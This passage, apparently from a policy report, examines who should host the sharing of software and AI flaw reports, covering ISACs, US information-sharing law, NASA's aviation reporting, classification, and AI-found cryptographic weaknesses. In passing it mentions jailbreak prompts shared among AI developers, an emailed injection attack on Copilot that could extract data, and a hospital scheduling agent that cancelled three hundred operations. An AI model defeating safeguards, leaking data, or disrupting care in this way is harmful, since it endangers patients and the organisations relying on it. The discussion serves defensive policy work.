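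Companies had practical reasons to withhold information from the FBI. Helping with a criminal case takes staff time, and news of a break-in can damage a company's reputation. Many also doubted that the FBI could protect their reports from freedom of information requests. They were reluctant even to say which of their facilities mattered most, so FBI agents had to guess. One agent told the auditors he had relied mainly on a telephone book. Agents listed more than 800 important facilities in one large city and 34 in another.

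But distrust only partly explains the lack of reports. The telecommunications ISAC said its members had seen nothing important enough to report, but nobody had agreed on what counted as important enough. Even among themselves, the companies couldn't agree on a threshold because they used different monitoring software.

Electricity companies did report to the same FBI centre. They had worked with the bureau before, and by October 1999 the two sides were testing agreed rules on what to report. The FBI centre had to log each report, acknowledge it at once and follow set limits on who else could see it. In December 2000 information from the industry helped uncover a potentially damaging attack method, and a public warning followed. An unpopular host can evidently get reports if it makes specific promises about how it will handle them, and Gold Eagle could do that without moving out of the Treasury.

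### How the banks' centre works

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit funded by its member firms. Doug Johnson, who sat on its board, said in *Testimony of Doug Johnson* (2014) that it had grown from fewer than 100 members to more than 4,700 by March 2014. By 2023 its members held $100 trillion in assets and came from more than 75 countries, according to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023).

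A member bank that finds a suspicious program on its network can post the details on the centre's sharing platform, email them to other members or send them to the centre's analysts. Software picks out technical traces, such as the internet addresses that the program contacts, and compares them with earlier reports. Analysts assess the submission, and the centre sends an alert that names the bank only if the bank agrees. Members can also receive the traces through an automatic feed.

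FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* keep regulators out of these channels, except for authorised staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own agency's systems. Every piece of information also carries a colour that limits who may see it:

- Red is for the recipients the sender specifies, and nobody else.
- Amber is for staff at member firms who need to know, and for contractors with a duty to keep it confidential.
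- Green is for members, their peers and trusted partners, including government ones, but not for public channels.
- White is for anyone.

Unlabelled information counts as amber. The centre's staff include liaisons to CISA and Britain's NCSC, but it shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's explicit permission. A court can still order the centre or a member to hand over confidential material.

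The rules list undisclosed flaws among the things members should share. If a bank had found the flaw in the image library and posted it without a label, thousands of other banks could have started protecting themselves that day. But only the bank that found the flaw would have been free to tell the two volunteers, or to let someone else tell them.

Dues and benefits both depend on a firm's industry and size. The FS-ISAC membership chart for 2025 has nine tiers. A firm in the lowest gets one login to the sharing platform, while one in the highest gets as many as it wants. An American bank or credit union with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical notices, and many small banks couldn't do much with more than that. But the best conversations take place among higher-paying members. The three lowest tiers don't include the twice-monthly calls about current threats,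 and only the top four include the monthly meeting of security chiefs.

### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

The best-documented success came during the Iranian attacks on banks' websites. The first large wave, in September 2012, disrupted online banking at some of the world's biggest banks. Banks, internet providers and security companies then began to exchange details of the attacks through FS-ISAC and several informal groups. The hackers sent the traffic from real, traceable web servers they had taken over, so a list of addresses from one bank could help another block the attack.

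When the attacks resumed in December, the banks coped better. SecurityWeek's *Brobot* reports that monitored bank websites responded reliably 94.86 per cent of the time in the first phase and 97.21 per cent of the time during a week in January 2013, so the failure rate fell by nearly half. The article calls this "empirical proof" that sharing worked, which is too strong, because the banks had also had three months to improve their own defences and the second figure covers only one week. Sharing very likely helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

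The article also describes problems with the sharing. Some early lists included machines that had attacked nobody. Most of the information went by email, so it was useful only when somebody was at a desk to read it. Some of it came with restrictions that barred recipients from acting on it, so banks could know about an attack and still be unable to stop it.

### Why the biggest banks built something smaller

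FS-ISAC had about 7,000 members by 2016. Witty said a day's worth of its material would fill four reams of paper. Members complained that warnings arrived late and without enough context to judge how much they mattered.

That October eight banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America, set up a separate analysis centre. FS-ISAC (2016) announced that the centre would study risks to the financial system as a whole and work closely with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center* reported that it would fund and govern itself. It was for firms that Homeland Security had designated as critical because an attack on one of them could cause a regional or national catastrophe. The founders planned to share its findings with all of FS-ISAC's members.

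These banks wanted more contact with the government, which complicates the claim that companies tell their peers what they won't tell officials. JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon, both founders, stopped sending data electronically to the OCC after its email breach in 2025. They seem willing to work with agencies that can help them, but much warier of one that examines them and failed to secure its email.

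The small centre has had trouble growing. In 2020 it became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, independent of FS-ISAC, and took in large electricity companies. The electricity companies left at the end of 2022 to work with the Energy Threat Analysis Center, according to a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2023). The letter also says that CISA told the banks in writing that it intended to change the centre's facility clearance, which the centre needs to handle classified information, then apparently reconsidered and granted it. A private centre that handles classified information therefore depends on the government even if it takes no government money.

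Like the eight banks, the largest American telecommunications companies have since chosen to share with a few companies they knew well, but for a different reason. The ISAC that GAO examined in 2001 included federal agencies, and an interagency body managed it. In 2026 AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and four other carriers set up their own centre to exchange intelligence more privately, TeleInfoToday (2026) reported. Keeping the group small limits leaks, but seven companies see fewer attacks than seven thousand would.

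### Free riders, outsiders and lost subsidies

A company that reports an attack spends staff time and takes a small risk, mostly for other people's benefit, while a company that only reads the alerts gets nearly as much out of the centre. FS-ISAC doesn't require members to share anything, but it offers a modest reward by considering how much applicants have shared when it picks members for the committees that set its threat levels. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, requires members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence. That suits companies that collect such information for a living, but a credit union with one technician may have nothing to send.

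Excluding outsiders is a bigger problem for a coordinator. FS-ISAC membership is open only to regulated financial firms and their trade associations, so neither the student who reported the image-library crash nor the volunteers could join. Security vendors can join under a separate agreement, but they can't use the main sharing platform. An ISAC for each industry would not solve this, because somebody would have to take the same report to several ISACs and hold them all to one embargo.

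Competition law also limits what members can do together. FS-ISAC forbids them to discuss prices, sales terms or business plans, including those of their suppliers. Its staff and committees may not recommend that members jointly adopt or boycott a product. If a maker refused to fix the image library in its product, the centre could warn every bank about the flaw but could not organise a boycott to put pressure on the maker. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law, and the 2015 information-sharing law gives companies further protection, but the ban on boycotts is still a sensible precaution.

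Dues work well for an industry with money. The Multi-State ISAC, run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, serves state and local governments, including small towns and school districts. Federal money used to let it offer many services free, but CISA cut part of that money in March 2025 and let the rest end on September 30. The centre then moved to paid membership. A large state can afford the fee, but a small town that can't may have nobody else to watch for attacks. An industry-run centre for volunteer software maintainers would have the same problem from the start.

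### The AI centre that the government planned

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's centre for testing AI models and the Office of the National Cyber Director to create an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive noted that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI companies could use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn hospitals or utilities.

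Under Clinton's directive, companies were to design their own centre, but this time the government started the design and was still working on it in February 2026, seven months after the plan came out. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft memo was going through the agencies and that there was no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes Andersen on the need for "the right balance" between government and industry leadership. The government had not yet settled that balance, which is the main question about any ISAC.

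IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using existing centres instead of creating a new one, though the technology industry's ISAC has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that AI attacks might need new arrangements, or it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing". Existing ISACs can warn their members about an AI-written phishing email, but they are less suited to dealing with a flaw in a chatbot, because the few companies that can fix it need to talk to each other.

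The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. Gold Eagle has taken on AI-found software flaws, which would have been part of the AI-ISAC's work. In February, Andersen said the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC's design right so that companies would not feel a need to form "a separate, parallel group". In August, an alliance that includes the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for such a group, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

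### What AI developers share already

In March 2025, the leading AI developers agreed to share three kinds of information without waiting for the government. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in their models, such as prompts that defeat safeguards; signs of attempts to break into or manipulate the models; and evidence that a model has abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

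An industry group is a good place to share prompts that defeat AI safeguards, because when one company finds such a prompt, engineers at the others can test it the same day. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of these prompts and used them to improve their safeguards. It gives no figures and no example of a particular fix, so outsiders cannot verify the claim.

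Only Forum members had taken part by the time of the update, though the Forum planned a trial with other AI companies. When CERT/CC published jailbreaks in April 2025, at least three of the affected companies (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) were outside the Forum and would not have heard about the jailbreaks through it. Hospitals and other customers don't get the information either, even when they could protect themselves by changing a setting.

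AI developers also have a harder problem with competition law than banks do. Banks can warn each other about a malicious address without discussing what they sell, but a handful of developers discussing which model abilities are too dangerous to release may come close to agreeing on what to offer customers. The Forum says its legal arrangements deal with this, but its members will probably stay cautious about sharing anything beyond technical details.

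Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group early access to Claude Mythos, so it shares a model more than information. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could.

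A company with access could search its own code and fix what it found before attackers had a similar tool. That is faster than the other arrangements because no one has to persuade anyone else to act. In the library case, the phone maker might well have been in the group, but the maker of the hospital scan viewer probably would not have been, and would have had to wait for someone else to find the flaw and report it.

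Anthropic had a good reason to keep the group small, since the same model could have helped attackers. It also admitted direct competitors such as Google, which is some evidence against favouritism. But one company still decided who got a head start. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be better suited to such work.

None of these AI groups is meant for the hospital whose scheduling agent cancelled three hundred operations, but Health-ISAC, an older group whose members include hospitals and their suppliers, might suit it. FS-ISAC, the banks' centre, takes reports of events that disrupt a member's business even if no hacker was involved, along with lessons learned afterwards. If Health-ISAC defines incidents as broadly, the hospital could describe its mistake there without giving its name. Other hospitals that use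 the same agent could then check their settings that afternoon, provided they were members and read the alert.

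## Whether companies will share, and with whom

Electricity companies reported to the FBI's warning centre once it had agreed rules for handling what they sent, but big banks stopped sending data electronically to the OCC after its email breach. The first case suggests that any host can get companies to report by promising to handle their information well, and the second suggests that companies also judge the host. If the promises matter most, the government could leave Gold Eagle at the Treasury and improve its terms. Limited evidence suggests that the promises do matter most to American companies, but foreign makers have more reason to care who the host is.

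### The sums behind a report

Suppose the maker of the hospital scan viewer finds a flaw that it can't yet fix. It gains by telling a host if

*V* > *aL* + *bE* + *cS* + *T*

*V* is the value of the help the company expects, such as a diagnosis or news that attackers are already using the flaw. *L* is the cost of a leak or misuse of the report, *E* the cost of enforcement by a regulator and *S* the cost of a lawsuit. The respective chances that the report leads to these are *a*, *b* and *c*, and *T* is the cost of staff time.

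The figures below are invented. They assume that a leak would cost the maker $2 million, enforcement $5 million and a lawsuit $3 million.

| | Regulator | Intelligence agency | Independent centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of help | $100,000 | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Leak or misuse | 1% = $20,000 | 5% = $100,000 | 2% = $40,000 |
| Enforcement | 3% = $150,000 | 0.5% = $25,000 | 0.2% = $10,000 |
| Lawsuit | 1% = $30,000 | 1% = $30,000 | 1% = $30,000 |
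| Staff time | $10,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost | $210,000 | $175,000 | $90,000 |
| Does the maker share? | No | No | Yes |

With these numbers, whether the maker shares depends on the host. But a law that completely ruled out enforcement and lawsuits arising from the report would cut the costs to $30,000, $120,000 and $50,000, and the maker would share with any of the three.

Such a law can't make a host's help more valuable, though. If the help were worth only $25,000, the maker would stay silent even with full protection. The law also doesn't reduce the risk of spying. If the maker thought the intelligence agency had a 10 per cent chance of leaking or misusing the information, instead of 5, sharing there would cost $220,000 even with the law in force, which is more than the agency's help is worth.

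The formula probably overstates how attractive sharing is, because it leaves out free riding. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model (*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, 2003), firms that share can reach the same level of security for less money, but each firm is tempted to withhold its own information and rely on what the others spend. Unless something rewards contributors, the arrangement breaks down and firms spend too little on security.

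Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition for customers. They found that sharing and spending on security technology reinforce each other, and that sharing is worth more to large firms and in industries where customers can easily switch between products. Firms in those industries are close rivals, so the result fits what banks say about not competing on safety. Both papers use mathematical models, which can explain why a company might hold back information but can't measure how much real companies care who hosts the sharing.

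### What the two laws cover

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information about critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to the Department of Homeland Security with a request for protection. The information is exempt from freedom of information requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Prosecutors may still use it in criminal cases. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

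The 2002 law covers vulnerability assessments, so a report about the scan viewer would probably qualify, while one about a phone's photo album might not. A company that reports only to the Treasury or CERT/CC can't count on this protection, because the law protects information given to Homeland Security.

The 2015 information-sharing law is broader. It covers companies that share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with the government or with each other, and shields them from competition law and from lawsuits over the sharing. As Inside Privacy notes, it also protects what they share from freedom of information requests and limits the loss of legal privilege. Regulators may not use what a company shares to take enforcement action over its lawful activities.

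The statute counts a security vulnerability as an indicator, so an ordinary flaw report qualifies for protection if the company first removes personal details that it knows are irrelevant. A flaw in an AI system qualifies if it can be used to defeat a "security control", which protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The emailed attack on Microsoft's Copilot qualifies because it could extract a company's data. A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon probably doesn't, and the law's definition of a threat excludes acts that only break a consumer product's terms of service. A report about the hospital scheduling agent that cancelled three hundred operations would probably not be protected either, because the agent defeated no security control.

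Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group for security companies, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he wanted Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

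The 2015 law also gives companies more legal protection when they report to some agencies than to others. A company that reports electronically to the federal government is generally shielded from lawsuits only if it uses Homeland Security's system or is communicating with its own federal regulator. The president may choose another agency to run a second system, but not the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

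It had less effect on who would eventually read the reports, because Homeland Security must pass indicators to other departments, including the Pentagon. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, records that CISA regularly shares these indicators with the FBI and the NSA.

It is unclear how much of this applies to Gold Eagle. The Wiley alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* told companies to check whether their participation qualified under the 2015 law, and suggested that a contract with the clearinghouse might fill any gaps. Many reports may qualify because CISA processes them, but a company's lawyers would want written confirmation.

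Neither law protects a maker from the consequences of the flaw itself, so a hacked customer can still sue over unsafe software using evidence obtained elsewhere. Shane Barney, the former federal security official who wanted clearer protections, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies would be most hesitant to share flaws that have no fix, and pointed to SolarWinds as a lesson. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, but two years of litigation is expensive even for a defendant who wins.

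The 2015 law also makes free riding harder to discourage. Under the statutory text at Cyber Policy Portal, agencies cannot withhold indicators from a company that contributes none, or make contracts depend on contributions. This keeps sharing voluntary, but it stops the government from using the most obvious reward for companies that share.

### A law that keeps expiring

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that Congress had moved the 2015 law's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026.

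The law had already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). It first expired on September 30, 2025. On November 12, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the second lapse seems to have followed that date. Companies could still share information during a lapse, but the law protected only what they had shared beforehand (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years, which 35 business groups asked for in November. The Senate's version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long renewal without new limits on officials' contacts with social media companies. Starks noted that the committee's leadership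 could change in 2027, which might alter the law's prospects. The committee's most senior Democrat is retiring, and the second most senior, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored a ten-year extension.

The law's first lapse did not clearly show how much the law mattered. A former Pentagon adviser, quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". An opinion article in CyberScoop later claimed that the volume of shared indicators had fallen by more than 70 per cent, citing "preliminary data" from unnamed industry groups and federal partners. But Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have put off new organisations.

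Neither account is strong evidence. Daniel's members must contribute intelligence to stay in the alliance, so they were among the companies least likely to stop. The 70 per cent figure is impossible to check. A government shutdown also began the day after the law expired, so any real fall could have happened because federal staff were at home.

### When the advisory councils closed

Oil and gas companies showed more clearly that the terms of sharing affect what companies will share. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework under which companies and agencies had discussed security in private since 2006. An energy industry representative told Cybersecurity Dive that oil and gas companies would not give the government the products of their cyber working groups "until we are assured that we have those protections".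 The industry also cancelled its spring meeting with officials. By July the two sides planned to meet again, but the Energy Department warned in its invitation that the old exemption might not apply and that the agenda would change accordingly.

The exemption was narrower than many companies seem to have believed. It let the council meet in private, whereas groups that give federal agencies collective advice normally have to meet in public. The council's records were still subject to freedom of information requests, although some could qualify as exempt from disclosure, according to a fact sheet from CISA (2024). Simple briefings could take place without the council. The fact sheet mentions no protection from lawsuits or regulators, yet Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* described such protection as the feature that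 industry valued most. Companies decide whether to share based on what their lawyers believe the rules are, so a host with good terms also has to explain them.

The department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on June 30, 2026. CISA runs ANCHOR-CI, whose councils can also meet in private, as CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported. It will last two years unless the department renews it. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, told Smart Cities Dive that the government still needed to deal with the legal risks that often stop companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents.

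The same department was the host throughout, so a change of host cannot explain why oil and gas companies stopped sharing. But the department had ended a 19-year-old arrangement with little explanation. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported doubts about whether the new administration could be trusted with sensitive relationships. The companies may have stopped because they lost the exemption, because of how they lost it, or both.

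### Full protection and few users

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system shows how little legal protection can achieve alone. Companies and agencies have used it since 2016 to exchange technical traces of attacks. It is free and automatic, and CISA hides the sender's identity. The 2015 law was in force throughout the period covered by the figures below, which come from the DHS inspector general's 2025 report.

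| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 18 | 87 |

One federal agency caused most of the 93 per cent fall in volume between 2020 and 2022, so the fall is weak evidence of a collapse in trust among companies. The agency had been supplying about nine million indicators and stopped because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into CISA's, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. An agency has little reason to fear lawsuits over sharing, so the 2015 law's protection against them could not have kept it sharing. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant,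 a cybersecurity company that joined that March and supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants.

The number of participants outside the federal government is a better guide to what companies thought, and it fell by nearly half in 2021 alone. The inspector general mainly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA also stopped promoting the system in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organisation found out about it only through its own research. But most of the participants who left did so before then, so the pause can't be the main reason for the decline.

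A more likely reason is that it wasn't very useful to them. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving information quality. CISA officials told the inspectors that participants struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry. The ten participants who answered the latest survey did find the system useful, but the inspectors had asked 135, and satisfied users were probably more likely to reply.

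In the inequality, *V* was too small. Companies left even though they had little to lose by sharing, since a malicious internet address reveals much less about a company than an unfixed flaw in its own product. The numbers somewhat understate the system's reach, because some participants are ISACs that can pass warnings to their members. Even so, a renewed 2015 law is unlikely to bring Gold Eagle many reports unless companies get useful answers back.

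### Why pilots report to NASA

The best-known argument that the host matters comes from aviation. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most of those who used it. Pilots were still wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead, though the FAA still pays for the system.

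NASA's staff remove identifying details from each report and return the part of the form with the pilot's name, which the pilot keeps as proof of reporting. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation another way, it generally waives the penalty for a pilot who broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA can't hand over names it has already returned, whereas investigators in the Tor case could subpoena what Carnegie Mellon's researchers had collected.

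The effect of having NASA as host is hard to separate from the effects of the firm anonymity rules that came with it and the waiver, which gives each pilot a personal reason to report. But pilots also report through the Aviation Safety Action Programs that many airlines have run since the 1990s, where an FAA representative reviews reports on a committee with the airline and usually the pilots' union. Written agreements limit punishment. Pilots seem willing to let the regulator see their reports if they know what it will do with the information.

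The NASA model would suit AI incidents better than software flaws. The hospital could describe how its scheduling agent went wrong without giving its name, and the report would be nearly as useful to other hospitals. But a report of the image-library flaw would have to identify the library, and an attacker could use that information until the makers had fixed their products.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

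Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might endanger national security. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

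The government issued the two designations under separate statutes. By April a California court had temporarily blocked the first, and Anthropic was challenging the second in Washington, according to BCLP (2026), a law firm that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In August the California court found that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

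The case adds a risk that neither information-sharing law covers. The Pentagon is a partner in Gold Eagle, and an AI developer might fear that officials would hold an embarrassing report against it in a later contract dispute. The appeals court majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer that reports a flaw in its model often has to explain how it controls that model, which might make its lawyers more cautious. Moving the work to CERT/CC would only partly help, because the Pentagon sponsors the institute that houses it.

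The dispute does not seem to have stopped Anthropic from sharing so far. It said in July that it would take part in Gold Eagle, and it continues to report thousands of flaws to open-source maintainers. But most of these flaws are in other people's software, and they are much less awkward to report than flaws in its own. Any effect is more likely to show up in reports about AI systems, or at smaller developers that can't afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts.

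### How to find out

Gold Eagle could run a fairly inexpensive trial to test how much the host affects companies' willingness to report. It could write one set of terms on confidentiality, permitted uses and reply times, then invite each company to report to one of three hosts, chosen at random: the Treasury, CISA or CERT/CC. If the terms matter more than the host, the three groups should report at similar rates. A second trial could use a single host and guarantee only some companies a useful reply within three days. Both trials should include foreign makers, because American legal protection would not bind a German court.

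The trials would need to record not just the number of reports but how serious each flaw was, how long the company had known about it and whether a fix already existed, because a company can report trivial flaws and withhold dangerous ones. AI developers could also publish how many flaws they find and how many they send to each host, which would show how many each host is not receiving.

Another lapse of the 2015 law on December 11 would provide a cruder test. CISA and the ISACs could publish weekly volumes from before and after that date, separating flaw reports from routine indicators. We would learn more than we did from the 2025 lapse only if the government stayed open this time.

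## What secrecy rules do to coordination

Getting companies to report flaws achieves little if the coordinator can't share what it learns. An intelligence agency can compare a report with secret information about attackers, but secrecy rules limit who may hear the result. For ordinary software flaws, the harm from those limits probably outweighs the benefit of the extra information. The cryptographic weaknesses that two AI developers announced in December 2026 are a harder case, because the NSA was better able to judge them than any other federal agency.

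### How classification works

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they authorise can classify new information. Fewer than 2,000 people had that power in 2017. Many more create classified documents, because anyone who draws on a classified report must carry over its markings. The order has three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, depending on how much damage a leak could do to national security.

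The government can classify only information that it owns or controls. A company's discovery therefore doesn't become classified just because the company tells the NSA about it, but the NSA can classify its own analysis of the discovery.

To read a classified report, a person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to see that report. Getting a clearance involves a background investigation and normally requires US citizenship. For the most sensitive intelligence, the person must also sit in a government-approved room with guarded entry, alarms, soundproofing and no mobile phones. The two volunteers in the image-library case would have none of this. The security chief of a large phone maker might have a clearance, but couldn't repeat a classified briefing to the uncleared engineer who had to write the fix.

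Agencies can get around this by writing a "tearline", a shorter version of a report that people with a lower clearance, or none, may read. Suppose the NSA intercepts a message showing that a foreign group is sending malformed images to a hospital. In the tearline, it might warn that attackers are using a flaw in the image library and advise hospitals to switch off previews, without mentioning the group, the victim or the interception. The volunteers would also want one of the malicious images to test their patch, but if the NSA could have got that file from only one place, sharing it might reveal the source.

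An embargo is much looser than classification. The makers in the library case agreed to theirs privately, it covered both Germans and Americans, and it ended on February 24. A maker that broke it would have lost the coordinator's trust, while an official who leaks a classified report can go to prison. Classified information usually stays secret for up to ten years, or 25 if it is especially sensitive, though the government can release it sooner. Agency heads may share it with people without clearances in an emergency that threatens lives or the homeland, but few software flaws would meet that test.

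### What the auditors found

In a 2010 Government Accountability Office survey of 56 company representatives in five industries, 98 per cent expected the government to give them timely threat information they could act on, but only 27 per cent said they were largely getting it. Homeland Security officials replied that their warnings had to be accurate, and that removing classified or law enforcement material could add days to the review. They also said they weren't allowed to favour one company over another, which made it hard to warn a particular victim. In the library case, evidence of real attacks would have cut the deadline to seven days, so a three-day review would have taken up nearly half of it.

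In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general also found that the department lacked tools that worked across its classified and unclassified systems, so it could not analyse and share threat information quickly. The department accepted the inspector general's recommendations.

Clearances were slow as well. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2018, when more than 700,000 background investigations were waiting. The government said it had cut the backlog to about 200,000 by early 2020. Most of the investigations were of federal employees and contractors, so the size of the backlog doesn't measure how many companies missed a warning.

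In 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to produce more unclassified warnings and to speed up clearances for people who run critical infrastructure. Ten years later, GAO still listed security concerns and timeliness among the long-standing obstacles to sharing. The audits are good evidence that classification slows warnings, but they don't measure how many attacks faster warnings would have stopped.

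### A secret test for AI models

Under section 3 of the June executive order (Federal Register), agencies share results from the classified test of AI models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model", but the order gives the developer no right to see the questions, the threshold or the reasons for the decision, or to demand them in court.

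It makes sense to keep the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and some of the tasks may involve flaws that nobody has fixed. But if the test reveals a way around a model's safeguards, the developer needs enough detail to repair them. When CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day and could later explain publicly what had gone wrong. Under section 3, how much a developer learns depends on the agencies.

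People outside the government also can't easily check the result. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, all of whom work for the same president. The order doesn't provide for an independent reviewer or an appeal.

Formally, this matters less because the order says that section 3 creates no mandatory licensing. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported, without naming the models or its sources, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. If the report is right, companies are treating the NSA's judgement almost as a licence. A classified test is a poor basis for a licence because developers can't contest a score they don't understand, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats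 rivals alike.

### Telling the government first

Before December, Anthropic had published its models' cryptographic discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

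According to VandeHei, the companies told the NSA and CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, and the private conversations had been going on since the summer. Google had also reported progress, to a lesser extent. The government asked the companies to pause such research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who said that all three had paused it, Anthropic since October and Google in November.

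The public first heard of the discoveries on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the advice.

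*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that secure websites, without saying that anyone had weakened them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and a US official told people they didn't need to hoard food.

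This arrangement combined the vagueness of a classified warning with the voluntary silence of an embargo. The companies owned their discoveries and chose to withhold them, but unlike a normal embargo, it had no announced end date and the people most affected had not agreed to it.

### What maintainers had to guess

Filippo Valsorda maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, so other people's software depends on his decisions. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many web connections, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The agency had told operators to look for these curves but still allowed a larger curve, P-384, and RSA, an older method, as temporary options.

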